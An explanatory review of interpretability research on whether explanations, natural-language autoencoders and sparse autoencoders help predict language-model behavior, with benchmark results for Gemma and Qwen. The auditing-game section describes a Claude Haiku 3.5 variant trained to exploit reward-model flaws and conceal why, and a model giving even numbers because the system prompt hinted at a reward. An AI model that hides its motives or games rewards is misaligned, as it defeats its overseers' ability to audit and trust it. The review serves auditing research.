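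Some of the gain from chains of thought may be leakage. In one published example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already states that the passage doesn't mention that office. Explanations that Llama wrote after answering added only 3.2 points. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' explanations to the user helped more than their chains of thought. Those chains were more than five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

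### Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can

In a stricter test of privileged access, researchers train the target model to predict its own behavior and train a second model to predict the target's behavior using the same data. If the target model still predicts itself better, it may be using information that the second model can't get from the data.

Binder and colleagues introduced this test in 2024. Hase and Potts (2026) summarize the result in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*: a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found no such advantage in predicting the effect of a planted hint, while Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) did find one on such a task.

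Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on more varied behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 24,000 examples each, to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change what a model did. They trained each model once on data about itself and once on data about the other. On new examples, neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Belinda Li and colleagues had used the same two models, so the choice of models can't explain the different results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that varied tasks require more training before it appears.

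This result is compatible with the small advantage of a model's own explanations, because the outsiders in that comparison were not trained on the target model's behavior. Such training may be enough to remove that advantage.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A gain near zero can mean that the explanation is useless or that the predictor didn't use it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the second problem. The target models were classifiers, such as one that assigned occupations to short biographies. The predictors were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. They saw some of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new texts.

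The classifier was right on half of the new texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct occupation would score 0.5. Predictors given only the task description and class names, with no decisions or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which requires matching more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

Explanations of very different quality could score the same. For one set of medical professions, one method associated "dentist" with dentistry and teeth, while another listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with each method. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

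A common remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor can't simply solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues showed that explanations can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Their baseline, which explains each prediction only by naming the predicted class (revealing, for example, that "Class 1" means surgeon), outscored every real explanation method.

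They recommend including such a baseline, testing several predictors, and choosing difficult tasks on which the target model makes many errors. Explanations helped most when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Their evidence is consistent with predictors relying on their own knowledge of the task, but it doesn't prove that predictors ignore explanations. More capable predictors may behave differently.

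Hase and Potts used a more direct safeguard, keeping only changed questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the target model's, so the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. They then trained models to write chains of thought that help a predictor. This training raised the predictor's performance by 35 points on prompts with a planted hint but raised accuracy by only 2 points on the more varied questions, so success with hints may be weak evidence about other kinds of behavior.

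### Predicting unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built a test from behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Gemma gave the wrong range for the values returned by randomNum(10, 2), 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. To find out why, an investigating agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The original parameter names, which suggest a range, had apparently caused the error.

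The procedure behind this case has four stages:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behavior and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

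Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. A claim states that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers drop claims that fall in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the agent considered worth testing. In the same case, for example, the agent suspected that the surrounding code caused the error, but Gemma made the error just as often when the function appeared alone.

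The researchers removed vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. The predictor estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline, it received only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also call one tool (an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE) up to five times. Each call to the NLA or SAE covered up to 32 token positions.

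The table shows the AUROC for the claims about Gemma.

| Predictor's evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target model either. Changing the number of calls or positions made no significant difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings. On a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning, the tools also failed to help with claims the baseline predictor was unsure about, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result.

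With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no prediction on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Weighted by the number of claims of each kind, overall accuracy was about 73.5% without the NLA and about 71.5% with it.

The explanations improved some predictions and worsened others. In one case where they helped, a user pasted output from a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable code, and Gemma misread one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The predictor had to estimate the probability that a claim was true. The claim was, in effect, that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. The NLA's explanations kept mentioning compiler optimization and never the decompiler, which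 suggested a memorized association. With these explanations, the predictor's estimate rose from 25% to 72%, and the claim was true.

In another case, Gemma used the channel name "xqc" in a tool call, although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied a default value from an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter.

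Karvonen and colleagues then looked for the missing information. The NLA's output almost always described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the NLA at every token, instead of only at those the predictor had examined, raised this to 1.2%.

Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. By themselves, they predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on this subset. Adding the clues to that predictor's forecasts changed the AUROC by only 0.001, so the transcript already supplied almost all the information they contained.

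Explanations by the target models did no better. Predictors gained nothing when Qwen models explained their own behavior in this setting, whereas Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 11% to 37%. A model that classifies patients from a short list of features can name the ones it weighed. The parameter names that led to Gemma's mistake are harder to identify, and a model that could recognize their effect might not have made the mistake.

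### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Interpretability tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden motive or secret and ask an auditor to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which described 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

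The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to show that the model had learned about these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Noticing chocolate in an omelette recipe wasn't enough. The researchers gave the auditor different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, searches of its training data, an NLA and an SAE.

NLAs raised the auditor's success rate both when it had no access to the training data and when it could search all of it. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations then described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE didn't help in either condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that connected the quirks. The researchers had trained it on ordinary text, and earlier work had found that SAEs helped on this task only when their training data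 included the invented documents.

The NLA result is limited in three ways. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights contained the invented paper too, and some of its statements may have come from those weights instead of from the activations. Such statements are still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but they are weaker evidence of what the model was thinking during a conversation. NLAs that read a later layer named specific biases without mentioning reward models. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that auditors found.

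### Why the tools helped in one test and not the other

In the auditing game, the important fact was in the model's weights and absent from the conversation. An explanation that mentions reward models when the conversation is about an omelette recipe stands out, because nothing in the recipe suggests them. The same applies to the taboo models' secret words. In ordinary behavior, the cause is usually something in the prompt. If Gemma reads a function with parameters named "max" and "min", an NLA that mentions those names doesn't show that they matter more than the rest of the prompt. The predictor needs to know how the names affect the answer, and the tools rarely provide this information.

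The baselines also differed in strength. A transcript-only predictor can use a frontier model's knowledge of how language models go wrong, which was enough for an AUROC of about 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues also gave two older Claude models short descriptions of four puzzling behaviors, including the replies in Russian to English prompts, that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs. For every behavior, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The NLAs may still have helped the original researchers decide which guess was right, but a capable reader could have proposed the causes without them.

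The auditing game shows that how much a tool helps can depend on the baseline, even when the model and the tool stay the same. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did help when the auditor could search all the training data, because the auditor then concentrated on the later stages of training, which didn't contain the documents.

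Finally, the auditor could do more than the predictor. It could talk to the model, provoke a quirk and then read the activations. The predictor could only read, because rerunning the model on an edited prompt would have revealed the answer, and steering the activations would have nearly done so. This restriction leaves some uses of explanations untested. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and steered the model with the edit, as they had done with the rhyme about the rabbit. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

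The activations may contain causal relationships that current tools miss, or finding them may require access to the weights. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader of the activations would do on these claims. Anyone who can rerun Gemma can settle them without a tool. The test therefore matters mainly as a guide to questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. For questions that an edit can settle, an explanation may be most useful for choosing the edit. A researcher could measure this by allowing every predictor two or three reruns and checking whether predictors with a tool choose more informative reruns.
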